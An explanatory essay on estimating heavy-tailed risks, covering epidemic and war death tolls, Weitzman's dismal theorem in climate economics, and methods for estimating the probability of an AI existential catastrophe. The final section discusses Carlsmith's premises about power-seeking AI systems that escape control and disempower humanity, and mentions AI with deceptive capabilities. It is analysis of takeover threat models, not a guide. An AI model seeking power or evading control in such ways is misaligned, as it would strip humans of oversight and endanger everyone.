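Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and found an index of about 0.62. They report its reciprocal, 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The mean would be finite if the reciprocal were below 1, and the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above that. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths and the recorded average was 13.9 million. For all epidemics on the list, the shadow mean was 7 million and the recorded average was 4.9 million.

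Cirillo and Taleb concluded from this that people should not compare deaths from an epidemic with deaths from falls off ladders, because falls cannot multiply. They also concluded that governments should not base precautions on the average forecast of an epidemiological model, because small errors in its parameters compound. They would rather plan for extremes, as Dutch engineers did when they used the distribution of the highest sea levels to design dykes. This advice requires only a heavy tail, so it would still hold if the index turned out to be above 1.

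*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the list and found that a lognormal fits it at least as well as a power law. Corral truncated the lognormal from below at 1,000 deaths, because the list contains no smaller epidemics, and set no upper bound. This lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics, whereas a power law fitted only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. For the 21 largest epidemics, the lognormal did not fit significantly better than a power law. But when Corral simulated epidemics from a lognormal, their largest tolls also looked like a power law, so the comparison of the 21 largest does not show which distribution is right.

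The estimated index also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A true power law would give roughly the same index at every threshold, while a lognormal produces a steady rise like this one. A positive Hill estimate doesn't prove that the tail follows a power law either, because the formula gives a positive number for any data.

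Theory offers some support for a power law. If each infected person infects one other on average, a simple model of contagion gives a power law with an index of 0.5, the value used in the worked case. Large epidemics may stay close to that condition because people take measures that slow the spread as deaths rise. Corral finds the argument reasonable but notes that more realistic models can give a different index.

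A lognormal tail can still imply very high expected deaths. Corral's has a σ of 3.60, and a full lognormal that wide has a mean about 650 times its median. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, as Covid-19 had when Corral wrote, the expected final toll was 109 million with the lognormal and infinite with an unlimited power law whose index is below 1. The 18 recorded epidemics of that size killed 21 million people on average.

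More than half of the 109 million comes from death tolls above 8 billion, which are impossible. The table shows the results of truncating the distribution at 8 billion.

| Distribution above 1 million deaths, cut at 8 billion | Mean toll |
|---|---|
| Power law with an index of 0.62 | 48 million |
| Corral's lognormal | 55 million |
| Power law with an index of 0.45 | 116 million |

The lognormal gives nearly the same mean as a power law with Cirillo and Taleb's index of 0.62. Lowering the index to 0.45, the value Corral found for the 21 largest epidemics, changes the mean much more. For estimating expected deaths, the bound and the index therefore matter more than the dispute over whether the mean is infinite.

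### What the record can decide

The record rules out a light tail, since one of its 72 epidemics caused such a large share of the deaths, but it cannot show how the tail ends. Corral's 2024 paper compares several endings for a power law with an index of 0.62. The curves for a sharp cut, a cap and the transformation are almost identical up to about 1 billion deaths, a toll that only 1 epidemic in 5,000 would exceed. A list of 72 epidemics has roughly a 1% chance of including one above that toll, and a list would need about 3,500 epidemics to have an even chance.

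The different ways of ending the tail still lead to very different means. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Corral calculated a mean of 2.7 million for a taper with a scale of 80 million, 18.3 million for a sharp cut at 8 billion, and 26.5 million for the transformation. The lowest is hard to believe because it is about a fifth of the recorded average, although much of that average comes from a single event, the Black Death.

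The list is also incomplete. Between 737 and 1485 it contains only the Black Death, while 11 of its epidemics began in 2008 or later. In Spain alone, Corral found ten missing epidemics that had each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb had tested the effect of gaps by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, and the estimated index stayed below 1. Corral objected that random deletion cannot correct for historians being more likely to record some epidemics than others. If small epidemics are more likely to be missing than large ones, the list makes the tail look heavier than it is.

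Corral concludes that calculating a mean from such data is pointless, because the result depends on the chosen model, and recommends other measures of risk. A percentile is more stable. When Cirillo and Taleb halved the upper bound in their banking example, the 99th percentile of losses changed by less than 0.01%, while the mean of the losses above that percentile fell by 13%. But as in the seismologists' dispute over percentiles, a cost-benefit decision still requires a mean. An analyst can at least calculate it for several upper bounds.

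### From past deaths to extinction

Estimates of the chance of human extinction depend even more on the tail, because they extend it far beyond any recorded event. Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2024) used annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of the world's population. In the worst year, conflict killed 0.99% of the population, so an estimate for extinction has to extend the tail to about a hundred times that share.

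Grilo first fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. The median estimate of the yearly probability of extinction was zero, the mean was about 0.6%, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. At 5% a year, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000, so a distribution can fit the recorded years and still imply an absurdly high probability of extinction.

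Grilo then used only Pareto distributions, fitting a straight line to the tail on logarithmic scales and changing where the fit began.

| Years included in the fit | Yearly probability of extinction from conflict |
|---|---|
| The worst 48% of years | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Years in which conflict killed at least 0.1% of humanity | about 1 in 100,000 |
| The worst 32 years | about 1 in 110 billion |

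The first result is close to an estimate by Stephen Clare, who fitted a power law to a different set of wars. Grilo prefers the last result because the worst years should be the most informative about extinction and 32 points seem enough for a reliable fit. But several points can come from the same war. Many of the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, so a few conflicts may determine the slope.

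Grilo also corrected the data for missing records, assuming that the catalogue captured only 4% of conflict deaths in 1400, rising to 100% in 2000. These figures came from the catalogue's compiler, Peter Brecke, who described them as little better than a wild guess. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

For epidemics, the estimates rose and fell as the fit was restricted to deadlier years. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo applied the Pareto method to the years from 1500 to 2023. The yearly probability of extinction was 0.02% when the fit included only years in which epidemics killed at least 0.2% of humanity, and 0.08% when that minimum was 1.3%. It fell to about 1 in a million at 7.3%, then rose tenfold when the minimum increased by less than 0.1 percentage points. A fit to the two worst years alone gave about 1 in 10^34. Those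 years had almost equal tolls, just over 10% of humanity, so the line between them is nearly vertical and implies a tail index above 30. Grilo rejected that result because it relied on too little data, and concluded that the record leaves extinction by a pandemic possible.

One reader of the post had fitted a truncated power law to the same epidemics and found that it matched them well and gave much lower probabilities of extreme death tolls. The reader also pointed out that the worst pandemics lasted for years, so yearly deaths understate their size. Grilo replied that yearly deaths suit a study of extinction, because a population can replace its losses during a long epidemic.

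Another reader questioned whether the worst years are relevant today. Those years were in the sixteenth century, when European diseases reached the Americas, and no population that large is now isolated from the rest of the world's diseases. Grilo agreed, and guessed that the yearly probability of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion, far lower than most of the fitted results. The reader was more worried about engineered pathogens, which the historical data don't include.

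The same difficulty arises with weapons. Cirillo and Taleb argue that wars can now spread across the whole world and that modern technology could kill everyone, and that neither was true for most of the period their data cover. Grilo answers that weapons also improved greatly between 1400 and 2000 without giving the distribution of war deaths a tail heavy enough to suggest extinction. However, nuclear weapons existed for only the last 56 of those 601 years, so the record contains little evidence about how a war between nuclear powers would end.

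## Climate damage when parameter uncertainty makes the tail heavy

The heavy tails of wars and epidemics are visible in records of past deaths. There is no record of a planet warming by 10 °C within a few centuries, but a forecast of climate damage can still have a heavy tail purely because analysts do not know the right parameters, even if every model they consider has a thin tail. The economist Martin Weitzman used this fact to argue that, under certain assumptions, people should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to protect against a climate catastrophe. His critics replied that the result disappears once the analyst bounds harm or utility.

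### Bell curves of unknown width

Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, and the analyst knows its centre but has to estimate its standard deviation from a few observations. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, points out that the forecast must then average over every standard deviation the data allow. The result is a mixture, like a logic tree with a branch for each standard deviation. Far from the centre, nearly all the probability comes from the widest bell curves.

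If the standard deviation has no upper limit, this mixture is a Student t distribution, whose density at a distance y from the centre is proportional to

(1 + y²/(nv))^(−(n + k)/2).

Here n is the number of observations, v is their average squared distance from the centre, and k describes how unlikely the analyst considered large standard deviations before seeing any data. Far from the centre, the distribution follows a power law with a tail index of n + k − 1. With the common choice of k = 1, the tail index equals the number of observations.

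The table uses that choice. It gives the probability of a value more than 3, 5 or 10 estimated standard deviations above the centre.

| Observations | Above 3 | Above 5 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 490 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 30 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 44 billion |
| Standard deviation known | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10^23 |

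With 30 observations, uncertainty about the standard deviation only doubles the probability of a value beyond 3 standard deviations, but multiplies it by about 40 beyond 5. If the analyst could be sure the standard deviation was below some maximum, the tail would be thin again, but the forecast of extreme values would depend mainly on that maximum.

### Feedback and the range of warming

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the earth's average surface temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Without feedback it would be about 1.2 °C, but warming causes further changes that add to it. If f is the strength of this feedback, the climate sensitivity is

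S = 1.2 / (1 − f).

A feedback f of 0.6 gives a climate sensitivity S of 3 °C, 0.8 gives 6 °C and 0.9 gives 12 °C. In 2007 Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker showed that a bell curve for f therefore produces a heavy tail for S. S exceeds a high value x only if f lies within 1.2/x of 1. Doubling x halves the width of that range and roughly halves the probability, so the tail index is 1 and the mean is infinite unless the analyst truncates the distribution. Roe and Bauman note that scientists have established a lower bound on climate sensitivity with great confidence but have found an upper bound much harder to establish.

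Weitzman took 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and treated them as equally credible. On average, they implied a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 7 °C and roughly a 1% chance that it is above 10 °C. He then added 0.067 to the feedback factor f to account for greenhouse gases that warming releases from soils, which raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and described both estimates as extremely crude.

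### The dismal theorem

Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much, and someone left with 1% of their original consumption values it 10,000 times as much. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman asked how much people today would give up to add one certain unit of consumption about two centuries from now. This amount is the expected value of C^(−η), multiplied by a discount factor. He applied the uncertainty to the logarithm of consumption, where a loss of 10 leaves people with 1/22,000 of what they had. With ten observations, a loss of 20 is about 1,000 times rarer than a loss of 10, but it makes the extra unit about 500 million times more valuable. As losses grow, the unit's value keeps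 rising faster than their probability falls, so the expected value is infinite.

More observations make the probability fall faster, but exponential growth eventually outweighs any power-law decline. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It holds for any positive η and any discount rate that gives the future some weight.

The theorem assumes that the analyst cannot rule out any standard deviation, that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and that the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption nears zero. It also assumes that the extra unit is certain to reach people, even in a ruined world, which few real investments would achieve.

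### A floor from the value of a life

Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, below which people die. He derived the floor from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Someone who gives up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk values life at 100 years' consumption. If λ is the value of life in years of consumption and η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. Surveys suggest a λ of around 100, which puts the floor at about 1%. Weitzman thought the value of civilization, or of all life on earth, should be much higher, which would lower the floor. For example, a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

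Suppose a catastrophe that would kill everyone has probability q. With Weitzman's utility function and an η of 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid it is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

For a probability of 0.5%, this is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The 83% is Weitzman's own example. The harm is the same in all three cases, since everyone dies. The world's population limits the number of deaths, as it did for wars and epidemics, but not how much utility the analyst assigns to preventing them.

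The floor's effect also depends on how much data there is. In a hypothetical example, η is 2, the logarithm of future consumption is centred on today's level with an estimated standard deviation of 0.5, and there is no discounting. If that standard deviation were known exactly, a guaranteed unit of future consumption would be worth 1.65 units today. The table shows how much outcomes at or below the floor add to this value when the standard deviation has to be estimated.

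| Observations | Floor of 1% | Floor of 0.1% | Floor of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 18 | 580,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 45 |
| 30 | Less than 0.00001 | Less than 0.00001 | Less than 0.00001 |

With five observations, the choice between a floor of 1% and 0.1% of present consumption largely determines the price. With ten, that choice hardly matters, although an extremely low floor still would. With 30, outcomes at the floor matter only if the floor is below about a billionth of a billionth of present consumption. Weitzman thought that climate change resembled the case with little data, and asteroid impacts the case with plenty, because astronomers know about orbits and past collisions.

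### Nordhaus and Pindyck

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's preferences. He agreed that tail events need careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. He is right that the infinity depends on the premises, since a floor under consumption removes it. Weitzman had already acknowledged this in 2009, but argued that removing the infinity leaves a large finite number whose size depends on a bound that nobody knows how to set.

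Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that heavy tails and the standard utility function together imply giving up almost all economic output to avoid climate damage. But he argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value is capped, its expectation is finite even with a heavy tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify paying more to avoid damage than a heavy-tailed one.

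Capping the value of an extra unit of consumption can change which of two futures gives it the higher expected value. In one invented future, consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to 1% of today's level. In another, it has a 1 in 10 chance of falling to a third. Otherwise consumption stays the same, and η is 2 in both. Without a cap, an extra unit has an expected value of 11 in the first future and 1.8 in the second. A cap of 100 lowers the first figure to 1.1 and leaves the second unchanged. A heavy-tailed distribution often puts less probability on moderately large losses than a thin-tailed one with the same spread, so a low cap can similarly make the expected value higher under the thin-tailed distribution.

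Pindyck's argument makes the cap more important, because the cap can change which risk deserves more money. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical form.

### Limits on warming and on damage

US Environmental Protection Agency economists Newbold and Daigneault (2008) put different limits into simple models in *Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions*. They started with three distributions of warming, each with a median of 3 °C and a 95th percentile of 10 °C. With no uncertainty, people today would give up 0.0196 units of consumption for one guaranteed unit in 100 years.

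A thin-tailed gamma distribution left that price unchanged. With warming allowed up to 10,000 °C, a lognormal distribution raised the price to 8 × 10^40 units, and Roe and Baker's feedback distribution raised it to 5 × 10^64. When Newbold and Daigneault limited warming to 50 °C, both prices fell to within 1% of the price without uncertainty. For uncertainty to add 20% to the price, the limit would have to be nearly 3,000 °C with the lognormal distribution or nearly 450 °C with the feedback distribution.

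No climate scientist expects 450 °C of warming, but the model assumes very mild damage. Its formula implies that even 50 °C of warming would reduce consumption by only about 34%.

In their next model, warming of 3 °C reduces consumption by 3% and warming of 10 °C reduces it by half. They used two damage curves that both match these values. At 20 °C, the algebraic curve leaves about 12% of consumption and the exponential curve about 1.5%. At 30 °C, the algebraic curve leaves 4% and the exponential curve less than 0.001%. The table shows the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avoid all climate damage, with warming capped at 100 °C.

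| Assumption | Algebraic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty about climate sensitivity | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Uncertainty, with a consumption floor of 1% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Uncertainty, with a floor close to zero | 28% | Almost 100% |

Even with the 1% floor, uncertainty multiplies the estimate by 15 to 20. Setting the limit on warming below about 80 °C for the algebraic curve, or 30 °C for the exponential one, would have made the estimate inaccurate. The 50 °C limit, which was generous in the milder model, is therefore too low for the algebraic curve in this one.

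Uncertainty also changes the effect of η. A higher η always reduces what people would pay when there is no uncertainty, because future generations will be richer and need the money less, but under uncertainty a high enough η increases the payment, because some possible futures are poorer than the present.

### A policy that depends on the floor

Real policies reduce warming without eliminating it. Newbold and Daigneault therefore estimated the benefits of two emissions policies, using the climate equations from DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The large policy follows the worldwide emissions path that is optimal in DICE. The small one caps emissions only in the United States, as a Senate bill proposed.

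| Assumption | Large policy | Small policy |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic curve, no uncertainty | 0.61% | 0.112% |
| Algebraic curve, uncertainty, 1% floor | 0.61% | 0.109% |
| Exponential curve, no uncertainty | 0.54% | 0.10% |
| Exponential curve, uncertainty, 1% floor | 2.7% | 0.77% |
| Exponential curve, uncertainty, floor close to zero | About 15% | About 12% |

They estimate that the small policy costs roughly 1.6% of consumption. The policy passes a cost-benefit test only in the last row, so with the exponential curve, whether it is worthwhile depends on the floor. The comparison is rough because the cost estimate covers only the United States. With the algebraic curve and a 1% floor, the uncertainty makes almost no difference, so an analyst could ignore it.

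Uncertainty slightly reduces the benefit of the small policy under the algebraic curve. The curve flattens at high temperatures, where little consumption is left to lose, so a wider spread of temperatures can lower the expected damage. Nordhaus found a similar effect in 2008, when he ran DICE 100 times with randomly drawn parameters. The average damage from an extra ton of carbon was $26.85, compared with $28.10 when he fixed every parameter at its expected value.

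Newbold and Daigneault attribute this partly to mild damage, since DICE assumes that 10 °C of warming reduces consumption by only 22%. In Nordhaus's runs, fast economic growth also raised emissions while making people richer and better able to afford the damage. A sample of 100 random draws has a 37% chance of missing a 1-in-100 outcome. Weitzman wanted simulations to sample the worst outcomes much more heavily, including losses of 99% of consumption. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) found that DICE itself produces economic disaster with plausible values for its uncertain parameters.

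### Averaging or multiplying the studies

The tail in these models also depends on how the analyst combines the evidence on climate sensitivity. Newbold and Daigneault collected 28 ranges from 21 studies, fitted a feedback distribution to each, and combined the distributions in two ways. Averaging them, as in a linear pool, assumes that the studies interpret the same data with different models, one of which is right. Multiplying them assumes that the studies share a correct model and have independent data, so each study narrows the combined distribution.

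| Method | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.23 °C | 2.49 °C | 3.42 °C | 7.45 °C |
| Multiplying | 2.04 °C | 2.22 °C | 2.24 °C | 2.43 °C |

Uncertainty raised the payment 15- to 20-fold under the averaged distribution, but by only about 1% under the multiplied one. Newbold and Daigneault thought the correct distribution lay between the two, and that most climate scientists would favour one much closer to the average. Many studies use overlapping data, so multiplying their distributions counts the same evidence several times.

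For decades, new studies did little to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) noted in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that the "likely" range had stayed at 1.5–4.5 °C for over thirty-five years. In 2021 the IPCC combined several lines of evidence and narrowed the "likely" range to 2.5–4 °C, with a "very likely" range of 2–5 °C.

If the feedback factor f follows a bell curve and the median climate sensitivity is 3 °C, lowering the 95th percentile of sensitivity from 7 to 5 °C cuts the chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. When sensitivity includes Weitzman's allowance for gases released from soils, the same change lowers its 95th percentile from 11.5 to 6.9 °C.

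The tail index is still 1, so the analyst still has to choose a limit. In the formula for the payment to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone, lowering the probability from 0.5% to 0.05% reduces the payment from 33% to about 5% of consumption if λ is 100. If λ is 1,000, the payment falls from 83% to 33%, the same as for a λ of 100 at the original probability.

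## The probability of an AI existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which either happens or does not. Analysts who estimate the risk of one from AI therefore produce a single probability, with no tail to truncate. Unlike economists who study climate damage, they do not have to decide how bad the worst outcome could be. Their result depends on how they divide the path to catastrophe into steps and how they combine the opinions of people who disagree about those steps.

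### Six premises multiplied

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives an influential early estimate of this risk. The estimate has six premises, all about the period up to 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would let them do.
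2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion.
5. This continues until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

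Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. If each were 60%, the product would be 4.7%. His own result was about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The 1975 reactor study could multiply failure probabilities only where the failures were independent. Carlsmith's premises can influence one another, because each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. Nobody knows the six probabilities. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers for their estimates, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article that turns the argument into an interactive model, puts the median of the resulting probabilities of catastrophe at 9.15%. A few researchers did not accept the six steps and gave no complete set of estimates. The model fits a distribution to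 the researchers' answers on each premise, and users can average the result with broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster.

### A survey with 42 answers to each question

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, had already treated the six numbers as uncertain. Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to test its own estimate of 15%. The essay used a survey of 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), on the assumption that someone would invent it, and set no deadline. They covered systems that escape control separately from systems that people deliberately misuse.

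| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Systems with the intended goals are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
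| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation on the survey answers. For each step, the program picked one respondent's answer at random, so a single run could combine the views of six people. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.7%, but the headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of their odds.

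The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of 5,000 odds is the 5,000th root of their product. An analyst then converts this mean back to a probability.

Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, though Bates attributed it to uncertainty that earlier estimates had ignored. The figures in the table, like the final estimate, are geometric means of odds, which near-certain answers pull upward. For answers of 50% and 99%, the geometric mean is 91% and the arithmetic mean is 74.5%. Using geometric means therefore raised Bates's starting figure, because many answers were high, and lowered the final one, because most products were low. With arithmetic means throughout, the product of the six averages and the mean of the simulation are both 9.7%.

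### Why the median falls and the mean does not

For example, suppose there are six steps, and the answers to each average 60% but are split evenly between a high one and a low one. The program draws an answer for each step independently.

| Answers to each step | Arithmetic mean of the products | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 90% or 30% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
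| 99% or 21% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

A typical run in the second row has three high answers and three low ones. Raising an answer from 60% to 90% multiplies the product by 1.5, but lowering it to 30% halves the product, so three of each leave the product well below 4.7%. Runs with at most one low answer make up for this, because they contribute more than half of the mean despite being only 11% of the total.

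The mean stays the same because of a general rule, which the *Model-based Approach* article writes for two uncertain numbers x and y as

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

E is the mean, and cov is the covariance, which measures how much x and y tend to be high or low together. If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero, and the mean of the product equals the product of the means however uncertain each number is. In the article's model, widening the uncertainty around Carlsmith's 5% lowered the median to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean.

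Positive dependence between the answers raises the mean of their product. Suppose the 90% answers in the second row all come from one person and the 30% answers all come from another, and the program keeps each person's answers together. The two products are 53% and 0.07%, and their mean is 27% instead of 4.7%. The effect was smaller in the survey, where multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a mean product of about 17%, compared with 9.7% when the program mixes answers from different people.

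Bates described the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If respondents who worry about one step also worry about the others only because they are pessimistic, mixing their answers removes a bias. But if they have a reason that applies to several steps, such as a belief that AI progress will be too fast for anyone to respond, mixing the answers discards it. The survey data cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, and assuming one rather than the other nearly doubles the mean.

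The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why astronomers have found no signs of alien civilisations. The fall in the median mattered there because they wanted to know the chance that humanity is alone. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain a million other civilisations or none, the mean would be half a million, but there would be a 50% chance that humanity is alone. For AI, the question is whether a catastrophe will happen, and the probability of that is the mean of the distribution of possible risks. If there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 25.5%.

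Bates mainly argued for looking at the whole distribution. A government might accept large economic losses to avoid a 50% risk but not a 1% risk, so finding out which it faces could be very valuable. This is right if the distribution describes facts that someone could discover. But the survey measured disagreement between people, and an answer of 50% may come from someone who thinks the outcome is a matter of pure chance or from someone who expects research to show that the problem is either easy or hopeless. The simulation treats both answers the same, although research could resolve only the second person's uncertainty.

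### Pooling forecasts of 1% and 50%

Suppose two forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1, so the geometric mean of the odds is about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and asks two experts without knowing which to trust. The case for the arithmetic mean is clearest when one of the experts is exactly right. For example, one urn has 1 red ball in 100 and another has 50 in 100. If someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball from it, the ball will be red 25.5% of the time. A bookmaker who used the geometric mean of the odds would charge 9 cents for a ticket paying a dollar if the ball is red, and would lose about 16 cents a ticket on average.

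The geometric mean is better suited to forecasters who each have part of the relevant information. Suppose one gives 10% and a better-informed one gives 1 in 1,000. If the better-informed forecaster learns more and lowers the forecast to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean remains about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested both rules in 2014 on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, but nobody can run the same test on forecasts of extinction.

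Geometric pooling also gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after updating on new evidence, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose both forecasters see evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, raising their forecasts from 1% and 50% to 9% and 91%. The geometric mean is then 50% in either order, while the arithmetic mean is 50% if they update first and 77% if they pool first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change the weights, because the 50% forecast implied a higher probability of seeing that evidence. Raising that forecaster's weight from 50% to 83% gives 77% in either order.

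The geometric mean can also give inconsistent results. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%. One attributes 49 percentage points to loss of control and 1 to misuse, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their forecasts for catastrophe as a whole gives 50% with either the geometric or the arithmetic mean. But if an analyst takes the geometric mean for each of three outcomes (loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe) and rescales the results to sum to 1, the chance of catastrophe falls to 22%, while the arithmetic mean still gives 50%.

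A single very confident forecaster can also dominate a geometric pool. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a trillion, the pooled figure is one in a million, yet few people would cross the bridge. The reactor analysts had the same problem with the three control rods, where an absurdly low bound pulled down the geometric mean.

In one study of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.8%. If the groups are making noisy estimates from the same evidence, 1.8% is a reasonable summary. But researchers found that much of the disagreement came from different worldviews. That makes the groups more like rival models, at most one of which is right, and favours the arithmetic mean.

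### The branches that the survey left out

All of these calculations assume that catastrophe requires every step to happen. One reader of Bates's essay objected that this structure was uncertain. Some researchers, including Nate Soares, think disaster is the default and that several things must all go right to prevent it. The reader proposed weighting several models, running the simulation for each, and averaging the results, as analysts do with the branches of a logic tree.

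Uncertainty has the opposite effect when the steps lead to survival instead of catastrophe. If survival required six steps with an average probability of 60%, the chance of survival would be 4.7% and the risk 95.3%. If the answers were split evenly between 90% and 30%, the median risk would rise to 98%. A survey with this many questions can also produce a confident-looking figure from answers that contain no information. If people answered each question at random between 10% and 90%, the mean risk would be 1.6% for six steps to catastrophe and 98.4% for six steps to survival.

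Bates agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure deserved study but said it would need a separate essay. A search for models with explicit probabilities had found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it, and Bates invited people who preferred another structure to publish a model that used it. Bates also doubted that a different structure would necessarily raise the estimate. The contest asked only about systems that escape control, Bates argued, and some extra routes to disaster would count as misuse. As a partial test, Bates merged some steps to leave four, which hardly changed the geometric mean. But the shorter model still required every step to happen, so it did not test the reader's objection.

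Even a small weight on another model can change the combined estimate a lot. If the survey's model, with a mean of 9.7%, gets a weight of 0.9 and a model with a risk of 80% gets 0.1, the combined risk is 16.7%. Bates also pointed out that the survey's model assumes only one AGI. If twenty developers each built one, and each AGI had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 28%.

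### The 2026 panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in a more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

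Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A large hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage, so this threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, and the results are not comparable with Carlsmith's.

The researchers pooled the panel's answers by taking their arithmetic mean. By this measure, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The two risks the experts rated most severe on average were AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm, and competition between developers or states, with a 16.6% chance. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%.

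The study's mean estimate of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval measures uncertainty in the mean, not the spread of the experts' opinions, and would narrow if more experts took part. The mean would be 21.5% if every expert said 21.5%, or if a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. The geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 21.5% in the first case and about 7% in the second.

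The figures also cannot be added because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as the highest single figure if one event could count under all of them.

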